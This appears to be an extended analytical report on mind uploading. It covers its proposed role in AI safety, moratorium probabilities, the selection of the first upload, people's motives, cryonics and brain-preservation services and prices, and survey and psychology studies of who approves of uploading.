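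Even a perfect copy might not deserve trust. *3. Uploading*, a post about the ethics of digital minds, disputes the assumption that people must be safe because they have human values. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite psychological findings that people who feel powerful tend to ignore social norms and feel less compassion for others' suffering. They call the problem of making a "safe Homo sapiens" unsolved. An upload would face temptations that no politician has faced, such as the chance to make thousands of copies of itself. The analyst adds that developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have tested the model far more thoroughly.

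The last comparison is unfair to uploads, because experimenters could record everything in an emulated brain and put copies of it through the same tests. Societies could also rely on institutions instead of individual virtue. They have long limited human power through elections, courts and rival officials, and uploads of different people could monitor one another. But the uploads would need to be independent in practice. A thousand copies of one person would probably share blind spots, and whoever owned the computers could switch off any upload that objected.

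The final objection is that the plan needs a worldwide halt to AI development. If a company spent years carefully improving an upload, its competitors could overtake it by improving ordinary AI, which is cheaper to run and easier to modify. Koene considered global cooperation unrealistic and offered uploading as a strategy that did not need it. He might have been right if uploads had been likely to arrive before AGI, but if AGI comes first, uploads can compete only if everyone agrees to hold AI back.

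### What a long moratorium would change

Suppose that AI became good enough to finish the work on emulation, and governments then stopped it from advancing further. Researchers could use the existing AI to build uploads, and the uploads would not have to race against better machines. The important question would then be how long the moratorium lasted. If its chance of collapsing is the same every month, the chance that it survives for *t* years is:

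e^(−t/L)

where *L* is its average length in years. The table assumes that it takes one year to produce the first upload and two more for uploads to do something useful.

| Average length of moratorium | Chance it lasts until the first upload | Chance it lasts until the useful work is done |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% | Under 1% |
| 1 year | 37% | 5% |
| 5 years | 82% | 55% |
| 10 years | 90% | 74% |

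A long moratorium would also weaken the objection about disturbed uploads. Researchers could spend years on animal tests and discard the first human attempts if necessary. They could not safely do this if a rival might release a superintelligence next month.

But extra time would also help biological researchers. In ten years, 10,000 of them could do 100,000 person-years of safety research, while 21 uploads running at five times human speed would do about 1,000. For ordinary research, uploads would therefore be most useful if the moratorium lasted long enough to build them but not long enough for people to solve the problem without them. The case for uploads would be stronger if the problem were too hard for any unaided human, because engineers might be able to make an upload more intelligent than its original.

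The timing of the moratorium also matters. Building an upload in a year requires AI that is close to AGI, and AI that capable might already be dangerous. If governments stopped AI development sooner, emulation research would continue at roughly its present pace, and even optimists expect an upload to take decades at that pace.

The analyst used similar reasoning to ask whether anyone should fund emulation research now. Spending $100 million before AGI might bring the first upload forward by about nine days. That helps only if the moratorium would otherwise collapse during those nine days, and the analyst puts the chance of this at about 0.3%. There is perhaps a 1% chance that the world agrees to a moratorium and that uploads turn out to be useful. In that case, having them in time might reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points:

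0.3% × 1% × 10 percentage points = 3 in a million

If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, this is equivalent to saving 24,000 lives at about $4,000 each. That seems better than the analyst's pessimism would suggest, but every number in the calculation is a guess. The analyst thinks spending $10 million might be worthwhile but $1 billion would be too much, because each additional dollar achieves less.

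Dalrymple believes an agreement to slow the most advanced AI is no longer possible, according to Cognitive Revolution. He blames China's effort to end its dependence on foreign chip-making technology, which he thinks leaves neither China nor the United States with enough reason to wait. He still thinks the two countries could agree to restrict the misuse of AI, but such an agreement would not give uploads time to catch up.

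### Who would upload first?

A successful upload could be dangerous if the wrong person were uploaded or controlled it. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) describes the fear that a psychopathic or otherwise antisocial person might try to be the first upload, acquire superhuman abilities and use them to dominate everyone else. The paper credits this worry to Sotala and Yampolskiy, among others, and reports that people with more manipulative personalities were more likely to approve of uploading.

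An early upload could use its speed and its copies to strengthen its position before others caught up. Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe how an attacker could seize the computer running an upload and replace the upload with a copy of someone loyal to the attacker. The first scans will probably destroy the brain and may well fail, which would discourage cautious people from volunteering. The volunteers might be reckless, but they might also be dying or willing to risk their lives for others.

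On present estimates, a selfish person could not do this alone. The first upload would need billions of dollars' worth of scanning equipment and thousands of chips, and it would start out no smarter than the person scanned. Whoever paid for the project would decide whom to scan and could turn the upload off. A ruthless billionaire or government is therefore a more plausible danger than a ruthless volunteer, and might choose to scan someone obedient.

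Feygin and colleagues propose choosing the first upload roughly as NASA chose its first astronauts. The project would advertise worldwide for volunteers aged 21 to 65. It would exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, a conviction for violence or certain psychiatric diagnoses, including antisocial and narcissistic personality disorders. The ideal candidate would be compassionate, dislike conflict and have little interest in power. Finalists would live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could afford, partly because it is harder to fake a personality for months than on a form.

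If the purpose is to make AI safe, Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload several AI safety researchers at the same time, so that if one upload went wrong, the others could oppose it. They would not upload the project's own staff or their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer. In a small field, it could be hard to find enough qualified people with no connection to the project.

One part of the procedure could favour the people it is supposed to keep out. Feygin and colleagues recommend making the personality tests rather long and tedious, so that only the most interested applicants finish them. They also say that the first upload would be rewarded with a form of immortality. Someone willing to do anything to live forever would therefore have a strong reason to finish the tests and to lie on them.

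## What reasons do people give for wanting to be uploaded?

Many people who want to be uploaded say they do not want to die. Others hope to escape a body they dislike, bring back a parent or find out how brains work. People may leave out embarrassing motives, but their stated reasons are still the best place to start.

### Staying alive

Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, calls brain preservation followed by uploading "a cure for death". The essay opens with an imagined emergency in which a scan shows that a swollen artery deep in your brain is about to burst. Ordinary surgery cannot reach it, but an untested procedure might give surgeons time to repair it. Hayworth, a neuroscientist who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, sees uploading as a medical treatment that patients should compare with dying, not with good health. He told MIT Technology Review (*A startup is pitching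 a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”*, 2018) that he would probably choose preservation if he had a terminal illness.

When Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," he was one of 25 people who had paid $10,000 to join the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that aims to preserve brains so that someone can upload them later. His statement is a prediction and doesn't explain why he would want to be uploaded. The deposit is also weak evidence that he strongly wanted it, because it was fully refundable and he was a leading figure at Y Combinator, which had put $120,000 into Nectome.

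Nectome promised on its website to "back up your mind". People usually back up a computer while it still works, but Nectome intended its procedure for people who were about to die, so the copy would replace the original. Nectome's co-founder, Aurelia Song, accepted that the copy might not be perfect, but she considered a simulation "close enough that it's worth something".

Some people want to be uploaded in case medicine can't keep them alive. Quartz's *If our thoughts live forever, do we too?* is by a transhumanist, someone who wants to overcome human biological limits with technology. The writer plans to live forever but also wants a digital copy, seeing no guarantee that biologists will conquer ageing and disease.

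Others fear missing the singularity. *Planning for Preservation in the Age of AI* imagines superhuman minds ending poverty, disease and ageing, then asks, "Can you imagine dying on the eve of the singularity?" The sooner people expect the singularity, the more painful it would be to miss it. For them, uploading is one way to reach the singularity if they die too early, rather than a cause of it.

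People can want more life without wanting to live forever. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston says in IFLScience's *Can We Live Forever?* that most people, when asked, say they would like about ten more years than they are likely to get. In a 2022 survey of 244 people interested in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, many said they were happy and wanted more time to enjoy their lives, according to Bored Panda's *People Are Paying Over $200K To Be Frozen After They Are Gone*.

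Some advocates cite long projects or the people they love. In *Less Dead*, Song (2026) expects people to start 1,000-year projects once they believe they will see the results. She also wants "our parents and grandparents" to come along. *Nectome All That I Know* (2026), written by a customer who bought two discount cards for preservation, suggests that technology workers buy a transferable place in case someone they love becomes terminally ill.

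Curiosity about the future is much older than computers. Benjamin Franklin poured three drowned flies out of a bottle of wine and watched two of them revive. According to Air & Space's *The Quest to Upload Your Mind Into the Digital Space*, he wrote to a friend in 1773 that he would like to be preserved in a wine barrel "to see and observe the state of America a hundred years hence".

### A different body, a better mind

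As a teenager, the journalist Jean Guerrero wanted to leave behind both her body and a divided sense of who she was. In her 2022 Los Angeles Times column, *I once fell for the fantasy of uploading ourselves*, she describes this hope as "Goodbye, flawed body. Hello, god-self." She grew up with a Puerto Rican mother and a Mexican father, felt both "white and not white," and thought she had to choose.

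The idea came from a game with her father in the 1990s. He helped her type her name on the family computer, saved the file and switched the machine off, which frightened her. Then he switched it back on and found her name. In the early 2000s she spent hundreds of hours blogging everything she could remember of each day. She believed a kind engineer might use the blog to revive her as an algorithm long after her death.

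Guerrero gave up her wish to be uploaded as an adult. After years of reckless behaviour she nearly died in an area run by a drug cartel, and she later developed an autoimmune disease. She says she learned from her illness and from the people who cared about her that she was a body as well as a mind. She wrote the column about twenty years after the blog and now calls the fantasy destructive, so she may remember its unhappy side best. But few other accounts connect the wish so closely to one person's life.

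People with failing bodies have considered alternatives as drastic as uploading. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), republished from MIT Technology Review, describes one of them, a head transplant. Valery Spiridonov, a programmer with a degenerative muscle disease, had agreed to let the Italian surgeon Sergio Canavero move his head to a donor's body, but he withdrew and got married. Critics say a patient who survived would at best be paralysed and need a ventilator for life. Canavero points to three pigs that walked unsteadily after his team cut and rejoined their spinal cords, but other researchers are not convinced the method would work for a transplanted head.

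An upload would not need a spinal cord. *A Controversial Cryonics Procedure Could Finally Make Immortality Possible* (tuzarapost, 2026) quotes Emil Kendziorra, who runs the German cryonics company Tomorrow Bio and argues that a brain is unique but that future engineers could recreate the rest of the body, in either physical or virtual form.

Some people hope uploading will make them more intelligent, either to keep up with machines, as Moravec wanted, or because they want improvement for its own sake. Shermer, in *Can Our Minds Live Forever?*, quotes a prediction of a "far healthier, smarter and happier race of posthumans" that would colonise the universe. Moravec's reason for uploading would weaken if AI stopped advancing, but the desire for a better mind would not.

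### Bringing back the dead, or leaving a record

Ray Kurzweil hopes to bring back his father, Fredric, a musician who died in 1970, and has kept his father's letters and other papers for this purpose. *Artificial* (2023), a graphic memoir by Kurzweil's daughter Amy, describes how the family helped make a chatbot from Fredric's writings. Nobody preserved Fredric's brain, so anything built from the papers would be an imitation model, however good.

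In *5 Increasingly Effective Ways to Achieve Immortality*, the technology writer Daniel Miessler suggests that a young person promise to do everything possible to resurrect someone who is dying and afraid. The young person would save the dying person's DNA, collect everything they had made and write down their conversations. The dying person could check and approve the record. A believable promise might comfort them right away, even if no one could ever keep it.

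In *Virtually Human* (2014), the biotechnology executive Martine Rothblatt argued for "mindclones", software versions of people. The goal is conscious avatars, but according to ChinaTechNews only unconscious ones exist so far. Digital Trends' *Do you want to live forever?* describes a more modest aim, a "mindfile" that records a person without necessarily continuing their consciousness. An article in Lightspeed recommends keeping records because nobody can read memories from a brain scan, and gives the example of the computer engineer Gordon Bell, who has used computers to store his memories. An autobiography is the traditional alternative, but it contains only the story the author chose to tell.

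Some people want uploading for society's benefit. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* argues that civilisation has always advanced by improving its collective memory, and says that 57 million unique minds are lost each year. Song told MIT Technology Review that parents can teach their children facts, but wisdom comes from experience, so each generation repeats the last one's mistakes with more power to do damage. A young person could ask an upload of someone wise questions that a diary cannot answer.

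### Space and science

Song writes that everyone is born in "twin prisons", Earth's gravity and the natural lifespan. The two are connected, because a trip to another star could take longer than a human life. An upload would need no air or food on the way, and the crew could pause it until the ship arrived.

Other people want to fill the universe with minds rather than visit it themselves. Guerrero attributes this ambition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and cites his estimate that the computing power of the stars could run at least 10⁵⁸ simulated people. But the estimate is little evidence of whether Bostrom wants to become one of them.

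Max Schons, who works on emulation, recalls in Asimov Press being motivated at first mainly by the risks of advanced AI. Schons thought that if researchers could transfer thought and behaviour from human brains into AI models, the models might share human values. Schons is now less sure of this because AI has developed so quickly.

Science has since become the more important reason. Schons hopes to learn how brains solve computational problems, and to let researchers try some experiments on a model before involving animals or patients, for instance in mental health. Above all, a model might help researchers connect the firing of neurons with personality and consciousness. An emulation would be as easy to manipulate as an AI model but would work like a real brain. Schons does not mention wanting to be emulated, which none of these reasons requires.

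### What each wish requires

At a conference in 2009, Chalmers asked whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person who went in for the procedure. He said that uploading was "going to suck" if the upload was not conscious, and that if it was conscious but somebody else, that would be good for them but not so good for him.

People often express different wishes in the same words, and the two questions distinguish them. Some wishes can be fulfilled only if the answer to both questions is yes, while others need only an upload that acts as the person would have.

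| What someone wants | The least that would fulfil the wish |
|---|---|
| To go on living, escape a body or see the future | The upload is that person and is conscious |
| To become more intelligent | The upload is that person and is conscious, even after the changes |
| To give a dead parent more life | The upload is the parent and is conscious |
| To talk to a dead parent again | It acts as the parent would, though many children would want more |
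| To fill the universe with minds | The uploads are conscious, whoever they are |
| To finish a project, advise descendants or help control AI | It acts as the person would |
| To leave a record | Somebody can read the information, even if no upload ever runs |
| To understand the brain | The model works as a brain does, whoever's brain it is |

The same wish can belong in two rows. A novelist who only wants her book finished could leave it to an upload that writes as she would, even if the upload isn't conscious. If she wants the pleasure of finishing it, the upload must be her. Kurzweil's hope is ambiguous in the same way, because a convincing imitation of his father might keep him company without bringing his father back to life.

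The least demanding wishes are the easiest to satisfy without emulation. A diary or an imitation model can preserve advice, and research on Schons's scientific questions can begin with a fly. People who want to survive have the strongest reason to insist on a brain scan, since an imitation model does not reproduce how their brain works. Their hope also depends on a philosophical question that better engineering may not settle. Guerrero wanted to survive but was only making a record, a difference she did not see as a teenager.

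### What companies sell today

No company sells uploading, but customers can pay to have their brain or whole body preserved in case someone later learns how to revive or emulate it. The Cryonics Institute, founded in 1976, charges $28,000 to $45,000, according to an article in Formosa Deportiva. Prices elsewhere vary widely. Those in the table come from Kiến Thức's *Hơn 500 người ngủ đông chờ đến ngày được hồi sinh!* (2026) for Alcor, Rambler's *Может ли заморозка мозга даровать бессмертие* (2026) for Tomorrow Bio, Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* for its own prices, and the customer's account for Nectome.

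| Company | Brain or head only | Whole body |
|---|---|---|
| Sparks Brain Preservation | $45,000 | $100,000 |
| Alcor | About $80,000 | About $220,000 |
| Tomorrow Bio | About €75,000 | About €200,000 |
| Nectome | Not offered | $250,000 |

Many customers pay through life insurance, and Kiến Thức describes most of them as engineers, doctors, teachers and office workers rather than technology billionaires. The companies appeal to several of the motives above. Tomorrow Bio advertises "a backup plan for the future" and invites customers to join a fight against mortality. Sparks Brain Preservation calls signing up "courageous and altruistic" and mentions benefits to neuroscience and humanity's long-term survival as well as the chance of revival.

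In traditional cryonics, technicians replace the blood with an antifreeze and cool the body to −196°C in liquid nitrogen. People originally hoped that future doctors would repair the body. According to Formosa Deportiva, researchers now tend to prefer emulation, which requires the tissue's structure to be readable but doesn't require the tissue to live again. But the antifreeze draws water out of cells and distorts them, and technicians often arrive too late. *Nectome All That I Know* estimates that most cryonics clients are preserved over a day after death.

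Nectome first pumps in aldehydes, chemicals that bind proteins in place within seconds, and then adds antifreeze. It plans to store clients at −32°C. The procedure must begin within 12 minutes of death, because blood vessels in the brain soon become blocked and keep the chemicals out. Clients therefore have to schedule their deaths. In Oregon, a terminally ill person can do this legally if two doctors agree that they have less than six months to live.

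Until the end of April 2026, Nectome offered preservation for $100,000 in advance. It also sold a $20,000 discount card, which took 10% off the list price immediately and another 9% for each year that passed. After *n* years, the holder would pay in total:

$20,000 + $250,000 × (0.90 − 0.09*n*)

After ten years, the card would cover the full cost of preservation. If the list price stayed the same, the card would save money only for someone who did not need preservation for at least seven years, so it suited healthy buyers who expected the company to last. The customer who bought two guessed that Nectome had started the year with about $750,000 and was spending at least $1 million a year. A separate non-profit is supposed to look after the bodies, so they might stay preserved even if the company closed.

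Song claims that the method keeps all the information that revival would need, according to current neuroscience. There is good evidence that it preserves the brain's structure. In 2018 a pig brain that she and the cryobiologist Greg Fahy had preserved won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation, whose judges checked that the connections between neurons were still traceable. In March 2026 her team described a version designed for use after a real death. A commenter on *Less Dead* pointed out that this version had been tested on only five pigs. The first two attempts failed because of misplaced tubes, and the other three succeeded, one after a 14-minute delay.

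By April 2026 Nectome had not yet preserved a paying client. Its pigs were young and healthy, and they did not die from the drugs that Oregon patients swallow. Those drugs usually take most of an hour to cause death, and sometimes several hours, and the brain may deteriorate during that time. The customer who visited the company estimated a 45% chance that full preservation would fail for at least a quarter of clients, but still considered the method better than ordinary cryonics.

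Preserving a brain's structure does not necessarily preserve the mind. In 2018 MIT ended a research contract with Nectome after reviewing the company's scientific premises and public statements. Fortune's *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (2018) reports MIT's view that nobody knew whether any method could preserve every kind of molecule involved in memory. In a recent survey of more than 300 American physicians, the median estimate was a 25.5% chance that preservation under the right conditions could keep enough information for revival, according to Formosa Deportiva. Shafaq News' *تجربة طبية تنجح بحفظ بنية الدماغ بعد "الموت"* reported in June 2026 that the biologist João Pedro de Magalhães regards Nectome's technique as a way to store tissue for research rather than a route to immortality.

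Nectome's staff sometimes describe the offer more modestly. Prisco (2026), in *Huge leap for brain preservation*, reposts a news story in which Nectome's Borys Wróbel says that clients would donate their bodies to science. Nectome would keep the bodies indefinitely, in the hope that someone could one day read out the information.

Before they die, clients say how they would like to return. According to Song, they can forbid destructive uploading, allow it only if nothing else has worked after 100 years, or wait until 1,000 people have tried it "and liked it". The last condition would protect them from an upload that went obviously wrong. But an upload that acted exactly like the original would say that it liked being uploaded even if it were unconscious or a different person.

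## How many people want uploading, and who approves of it?

In surveys, between about a fifth and two-fifths of people say they would have their mind put on a computer. Their answers depend on how rich they are, what they are told uploading would offer and whether they are asked to imagine that they are dying. Very few people have paid for brain preservation, the closest service on sale. Psychologists have mostly studied whether people find it morally acceptable for somebody else to upload.

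### Would you upload if you were dying?

*Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 128 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The survey ran in two rounds, in February 2023 and from November 2023 to February 2024. Of those surveyed, 38% said they would upload if their physical body were dying, and many of the others were unsure.

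Before answering, the participants spent about an hour on a website that told the stories of two uploaded men, using clips from the television comedy *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. Thornton had surveyed 82 people in 2020 without the website, and just over a quarter would have uploaded, while almost twice as many would not. Thornton and colleagues conclude that people have become more favorable to uploading. The difference is about 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13, so the samples are too small to show that more people would now upload. The stories may also have changed people's minds, and the study had no control group that skipped them.

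The participants then ranked their top three benefits and top three worries from two lists. A first choice earned three points, a second choice two and a third choice one.

| Most appealing | Points | Most worrying | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being there for loved ones after death | 165 | Mental abuse or torture | 95 |
| More happiness and well-being | 98 | Life losing its meaning | 71 |
| No physical pain | 81 | Hacking and lack of privacy | 66 |
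| Continuing to learn and develop | 75 | Being just a copy or clone | 66 |

Better cognitive abilities received only 32 points, so few people shared Moravec's wish to keep up with the machines. The participants also mentioned loved ones most often when they described in their own words what would make an upload's life worth living, which matters because a ready-made list can suggest answers to the people ranking it.

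Many of them did not want to live forever. 41% preferred a fixed extension of a length they chose, over a third preferred immortality, and just under a quarter wanted neither. Some feared boredom, or a life sentence with no way to die.

The kind of body mattered too. Just over half wanted a physical one, and a substantial share of the rest said it would depend on the form. Living as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular choice, and most people did not like the idea of a robot body either. Those are the two kinds of body that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap describes for uploads. Only 28% would accept existing as a copy, so some of the 38% might change their minds if they came to believe that uploading would only produce a copy.

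### Rich people and the promise of eternal youth

A larger poll suggests that willingness rises with income. Mikhail (2023), in *Wealthy Americans will go to the extreme to live longer*, describes a survey of more than 3,000 Americans by A/B Consulting and the venture capital firm Maveron, released in June 2023. Among respondents with household incomes above $250,000, 41% said they would download their brain onto a computer to live forever, compared with 19% of those with household incomes below $50,000.

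The richer group was also about twice as willing to edit the genes of future children (40% against 20%) and to take potentially risky medicines for chronic health problems (42% against 19%), so the gap probably reflects a general openness to risky new technology more than a special interest in uploading. Richer people also have more reason to expect they could afford uploading.

The question's wording, which was about downloading one's brain "to live forever", implied that the procedure would work. Two British polls suggest how much such promises affect people's answers. In Theos/Faraday's *Science & Religion* (2022), 19% of 5,153 people agreed that they would like to live forever if scientists could engineer it, and 60% rejected the idea. Men were about twice as likely as women to want it (25% against 12%). YouGov's *Will it be possible to live forever?* asked people to imagine that they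 would stop ageing, keep their body at whatever age they liked best and stay mentally sharp. On those terms, 41% said they would live forever and 42% said they would not.

The two polls were separate, so other differences between them may have contributed. But many people who turn down immortality may be picturing endless old age. Similarly, a pollster could probably raise support for uploading by describing a healthy life afterwards, or lower it by describing a machine that slices up the brain.

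### Saying yes and signing up

Cryopreservation lets us compare what people say with what they do. Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra (2021), in *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation*, advertised a questionnaire on Craigslist in 36 American cities in July 2020, offering a chance to win a $100 gift card, and received 1,478 valid responses. When asked if they had signed up for cryopreservation, 20% said they had not but were interested. Asked separately what should happen to their body, 6% said they intended to be cryopreserved.

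If 6% of American adults felt that way, that would be about 15 million people. At the time, about 3,100 living people had made legal and financial arrangements for cryopreservation, and companies had preserved about 400 people. Of the respondents who intended to be cryopreserved, 81% had taken no steps to make it official, such as telling their family or writing a will.

The sample was unusual. The advertisement mentioned "brain freezing", which may have attracted people who already knew about it, and 96% of respondents called themselves tech-savvy. They were also younger and poorer than the average American. The authors belonged to the European Biostasis Foundation, and one of them runs the cryonics company Tomorrow Bio, so they had an interest in finding demand. But sampling alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the few thousand actual customers and the millions the survey implies.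 The most common reason respondents gave for not having signed up was that they had never thought about it before (49%), followed by the expense (39%).

People who say yes to uploading in a survey have probably given it little thought. A working upload service might still attract a larger share of them than cryonics has, because cryonics customers pay for a procedure nobody knows how to reverse. In Gillett and colleagues' survey, 42% of respondents were pessimistic about the chances of cryonics working.

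In the same survey, people who said that death frightened them were no more likely than others to find cryopreservation exciting and plan to look into it (correlation 0.03). Interest was somewhat more likely among people who wanted to see the future (0.16) and those who wanted a much longer life (0.22). As in Thornton's study, other people mattered a great deal. The most common worry, which 45% shared, was waking up without their loved ones, and 29% said they would be much more likely to sign up if their loved ones did too.

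### A copy made by AI

EduBrain, a company that sells an AI study aid, surveyed 3,000 Americans about preserving themselves with AI after their death. The respondents were aged 18 to 60, according to *The generation that uses AI the most isn’t the one you think* (February 2026), and included 1,000 people from each of three generations, according to Government Technology's *Which generation most wants to be preserved with AI?*.

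| Generation | Would preserve themselves | Would preserve relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Gen Z (the youngest) | 25% | 27% |
| Millennials | 33% | 23% |
| Gen X (the oldest) | 10% | Under 10% |

EduBrain, which ran this poll, benefits from attention to AI. The poll left out everyone over 60, for whom the question is most pressing. It also asked about imitation models, which EduBrain's head of AI development, Harry Southworth, described as "far from fully encoding a human mind" in TechRadar's *‘Our mind isn’t a dataset’*. A millennial who says yes may want to leave something behind for their family without expecting to live on.

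If a quarter of young adults would preserve their relatives as chatbots and only a tenth of Gen X would choose this for themselves, some parents could be preserved against their wishes. TechRadar's writer, who is Gen X, found this galling.

Academic research on these services suggests that people are more cautious than the poll indicates. *Should death do us part?*, which summarises recent studies of AI "digital immortality", describes people as curious but often sceptical. Their worries about authenticity, control and emotional effects frequently outweigh the benefits they see.

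### The scientist who wakes up in a computer

Most of what psychologists know about attitudes to uploading comes from one research group at the University of Helsinki, which has used versions of the same short story since its first study. In it, a scientist uploads himself by gradual replacement, using tiny machines that he puts into his body. When the machines finish, his body falls limp and he wakes up inside a computer. Readers rate statements such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct fashion" from 1 to 7, and the average is their approval score.

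Approving of the scientist's decision is different from wanting to do the same. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, compare this to how most people do not need glasses but have no moral objection to others wearing them. Someone might also want to be uploaded and still think it wrong. In the story, the scientist wakes up, which removes the biggest doubt about uploading. A reader who thinks a real upload would be an unconscious copy has to set that belief aside or ignore the story.

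*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reported a pilot and three further studies with 952 participants in all. The table gives the three main results. Each number is the change in approval, in points on the seven-point scale, associated with a one-point rise in the trait, holding the other traits in the analysis constant.

| Study | Participants | Interest in science fiction | Purity norms | Sexual disgust |
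|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 268 Americans, online | +0.10 | −0.25 | Not reported |
| Study 1 | 160 visitors to a Finnish library | +0.24 | −0.27 | Not measured |
| Study 2 | 221 visitors to the same library | +0.29 | −0.27 | −0.20 |
| Study 3 | 303 Finnish students, online | +0.21 | −0.14 | −0.17 |

In Finland, interest in science fiction was the factor most consistently linked to people's views on uploading. In Study 2, the keenest possible fan would score about 1.7 points higher than an otherwise similar person with no interest in the genre. Men and women also gave different answers on average, but the difference largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for interest in science fiction. Science fiction may make uploading seem less strange, or people who already like such ideas may seek out the genre. A questionnaire that measures interest in science fiction and views on uploading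 at the same time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Purity norms are moral rules about decency, chastity and keeping the body or soul undefiled. To measure sexual disgust, researchers ask people how disgusting they would find experiences such as overhearing strangers having sex. The scores predict views about uploading, perhaps because people who score high object to treating a person, or a soul, as an object. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

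Ordinary squeamishness did not seem to be the reason. Sensitivity to germs and dirt made no difference, and the link with purity remained when the scientist swallowed a capsule instead of injecting himself. Few participants were revolted by the story itself. On average, they rated it below 3 out of 7 for how disgusting or "dirty" it was.

In Study 1, the researchers also varied whether the scientist moved his mind into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, and this made no clear difference to approval. In Study 2, it did not matter whether his heart stopped along with his brain. Each version had only 40 to 55 readers, so these experiments could have missed a modest effect.

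Scores on a standard personality questionnaire did not predict approval, and neither did skill at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes. The pilot also tested whether supporters are more rational, an idea prompted by the online forum LessWrong, where many advocates of uploading gather. People who enjoyed analytical thinking approved more, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for purity norms. Religious Americans disapproved more than others with similar purity norms, while religious Finns did not.

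All the traits together accounted for about a third of the differences between people in the best of these analyses, and for 9% in Study 3.

### Fear of death, and a scale that may be upside down

Laakasuo and colleagues also report, from Study 2 alone, that people who fear death approve more of uploading. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of death anxiety went with 0.15 points more approval, though the true figure could plausibly have been as low as 0.01. When the researchers added sexual disgust to the analysis, the estimate fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant, a small change to a result that was already borderline. Gillett and colleagues, with more than six times as many respondents, found almost no link between fear of death and interest in cryopreservation. Because the procedures differ, both findings can be correct, but neither gives much reason to think that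 the people most afraid of death are the most interested in either procedure.

The paper's abstract may state a second finding from Study 2 backwards. It says that people who condemn suicide were more accepting of uploading. But all four statements in the questionnaire endorsed accepting suicide, for example "People should have the right to take their own lives", and the method section says that higher scores mean more approval of suicide. Higher scores went with more approval of uploading (0.15). Taken literally, this means that people who accept suicide also tend to accept uploading.

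The published conclusion would be right only if the researchers had reversed the scores without saying so. Another of their results makes that unlikely. When they controlled for moral values such as purity, the link fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. That would be expected if people with strong purity norms tend to reject both suicide and uploading. If high scores meant condemning suicide, controlling for purity should have strengthened the link.

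The error would matter because Laakasuo and colleagues used the finding to argue that people see uploading as a way of extending life rather than as a kind of death. If the scale was reversed, the same data are weak evidence that some people object to uploading because it looks like suicide. In 2023 Laakasuo and colleagues suggested that readers might see the story as a suicide, since the scientist acts alone and leaves behind a lifeless body.

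### Do manipulative people approve more?

The 2021 study tested the worry that selfish people would be the first to upload. Laakasuo and colleagues recruited 1,007 English speakers through Prolific and measured three "dark" traits with a short questionnaire. Machiavellianism is a calculating readiness to manipulate others ("I like to use clever manipulation to get my way"). Psychopathy here means callousness and impulsiveness well short of a clinical diagnosis. Narcissism is self-importance and a desire for attention. The participants also judged 12 dilemmas, such as whether to push one person in front of a runaway trolley to save several others. People who find such acts acceptable score high on utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one with the best overall results.

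| Trait | Correlation with approval of uploading |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian answers to dilemmas | 0.26 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.18 |
| Psychopathy | 0.15 |
| Narcissism | −0.01 |
| Disgust at germs and dirt | −0.08 |
| Sexual disgust | −0.32 |

Before collecting the data, the researchers registered a prediction about psychopathy. In the planned analysis, which took the other traits into account, psychopathy had only a weak link with approval, and the link was no longer significant after they removed a part of the model that had not worked. They then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, which fitted the data better and became the paper's main result. They label this analysis as exploratory, and plausibly suggest that impulsive people may not care about a technology whose benefits are far off, while schemers might. But trying a second trait after the first disappoints gives researchers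 an extra chance of finding something by luck, so the result needs a fresh sample to confirm it.

Machiavellianism has a correlation of 0.18 with approval, which accounts for about 3% of the differences in approval, though Laakasuo and colleagues call the association strong. If both scores follow a bell curve, someone with above-average Machiavellianism has about a 56% chance of approving more than average, compared with 50% if there were no connection. Sexual disgust is a better predictor, and it remained one after the researchers accounted for political conservatism. Conservatives also approved less, whatever their level of disgust.

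Participants in this study did not say whether they wanted to be uploaded or to go first, so it gives only indirect support to the fear that volunteers would be selfish. Narcissism had no connection with approval of uploading, which counts against the view that people want to upload out of vanity.

A smaller study found almost no link between the dark traits and positive expectations of uploading. Grinschgl, Tawakol and Neubauer (2022), in *Human enhancement and personality*, asked 199 people, most of them university students, what would happen if someone could upload their brain and so become immortal. Participants had six minutes to list up to ten consequences, and independent raters scored each answer from negative to positive. The correlations with positive answers were 0.01 for Machiavellianism, 0.04 for psychopathy and −0.05 for grandiose narcissism.

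With so few participants, the true correlation for Machiavellianism could be anywhere between about −0.13 and 0.15. The task also didn't measure approval, since a person can list many drawbacks of a technology and still think that others should be free to use it. People who scored higher on openness, a trait linked with curiosity and imagination, wrote more negative answers (−0.17), perhaps only because they were better at imagining what could go wrong. Grinschgl and colleagues found that all their personality measures together did not significantly predict how positive people were about uploading. Answers about uploading were, on average, less negative than those about changing personality with drugs or choosing a child's genes.

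### People who expect an afterlife

In 2023 Laakasuo and colleagues analysed previously unpublished answers from the 1,007 people in the 2021 study. Because the two papers share a sample, any peculiarity of that sample affects both. These analyses were also exploratory.

| Belief about what happens after death | People | Average approval (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness ends | 298 | 4.58 |
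| Uncertain | 369 | 4.21 |
| Consciousness survives in some form | 340 | 3.91 |

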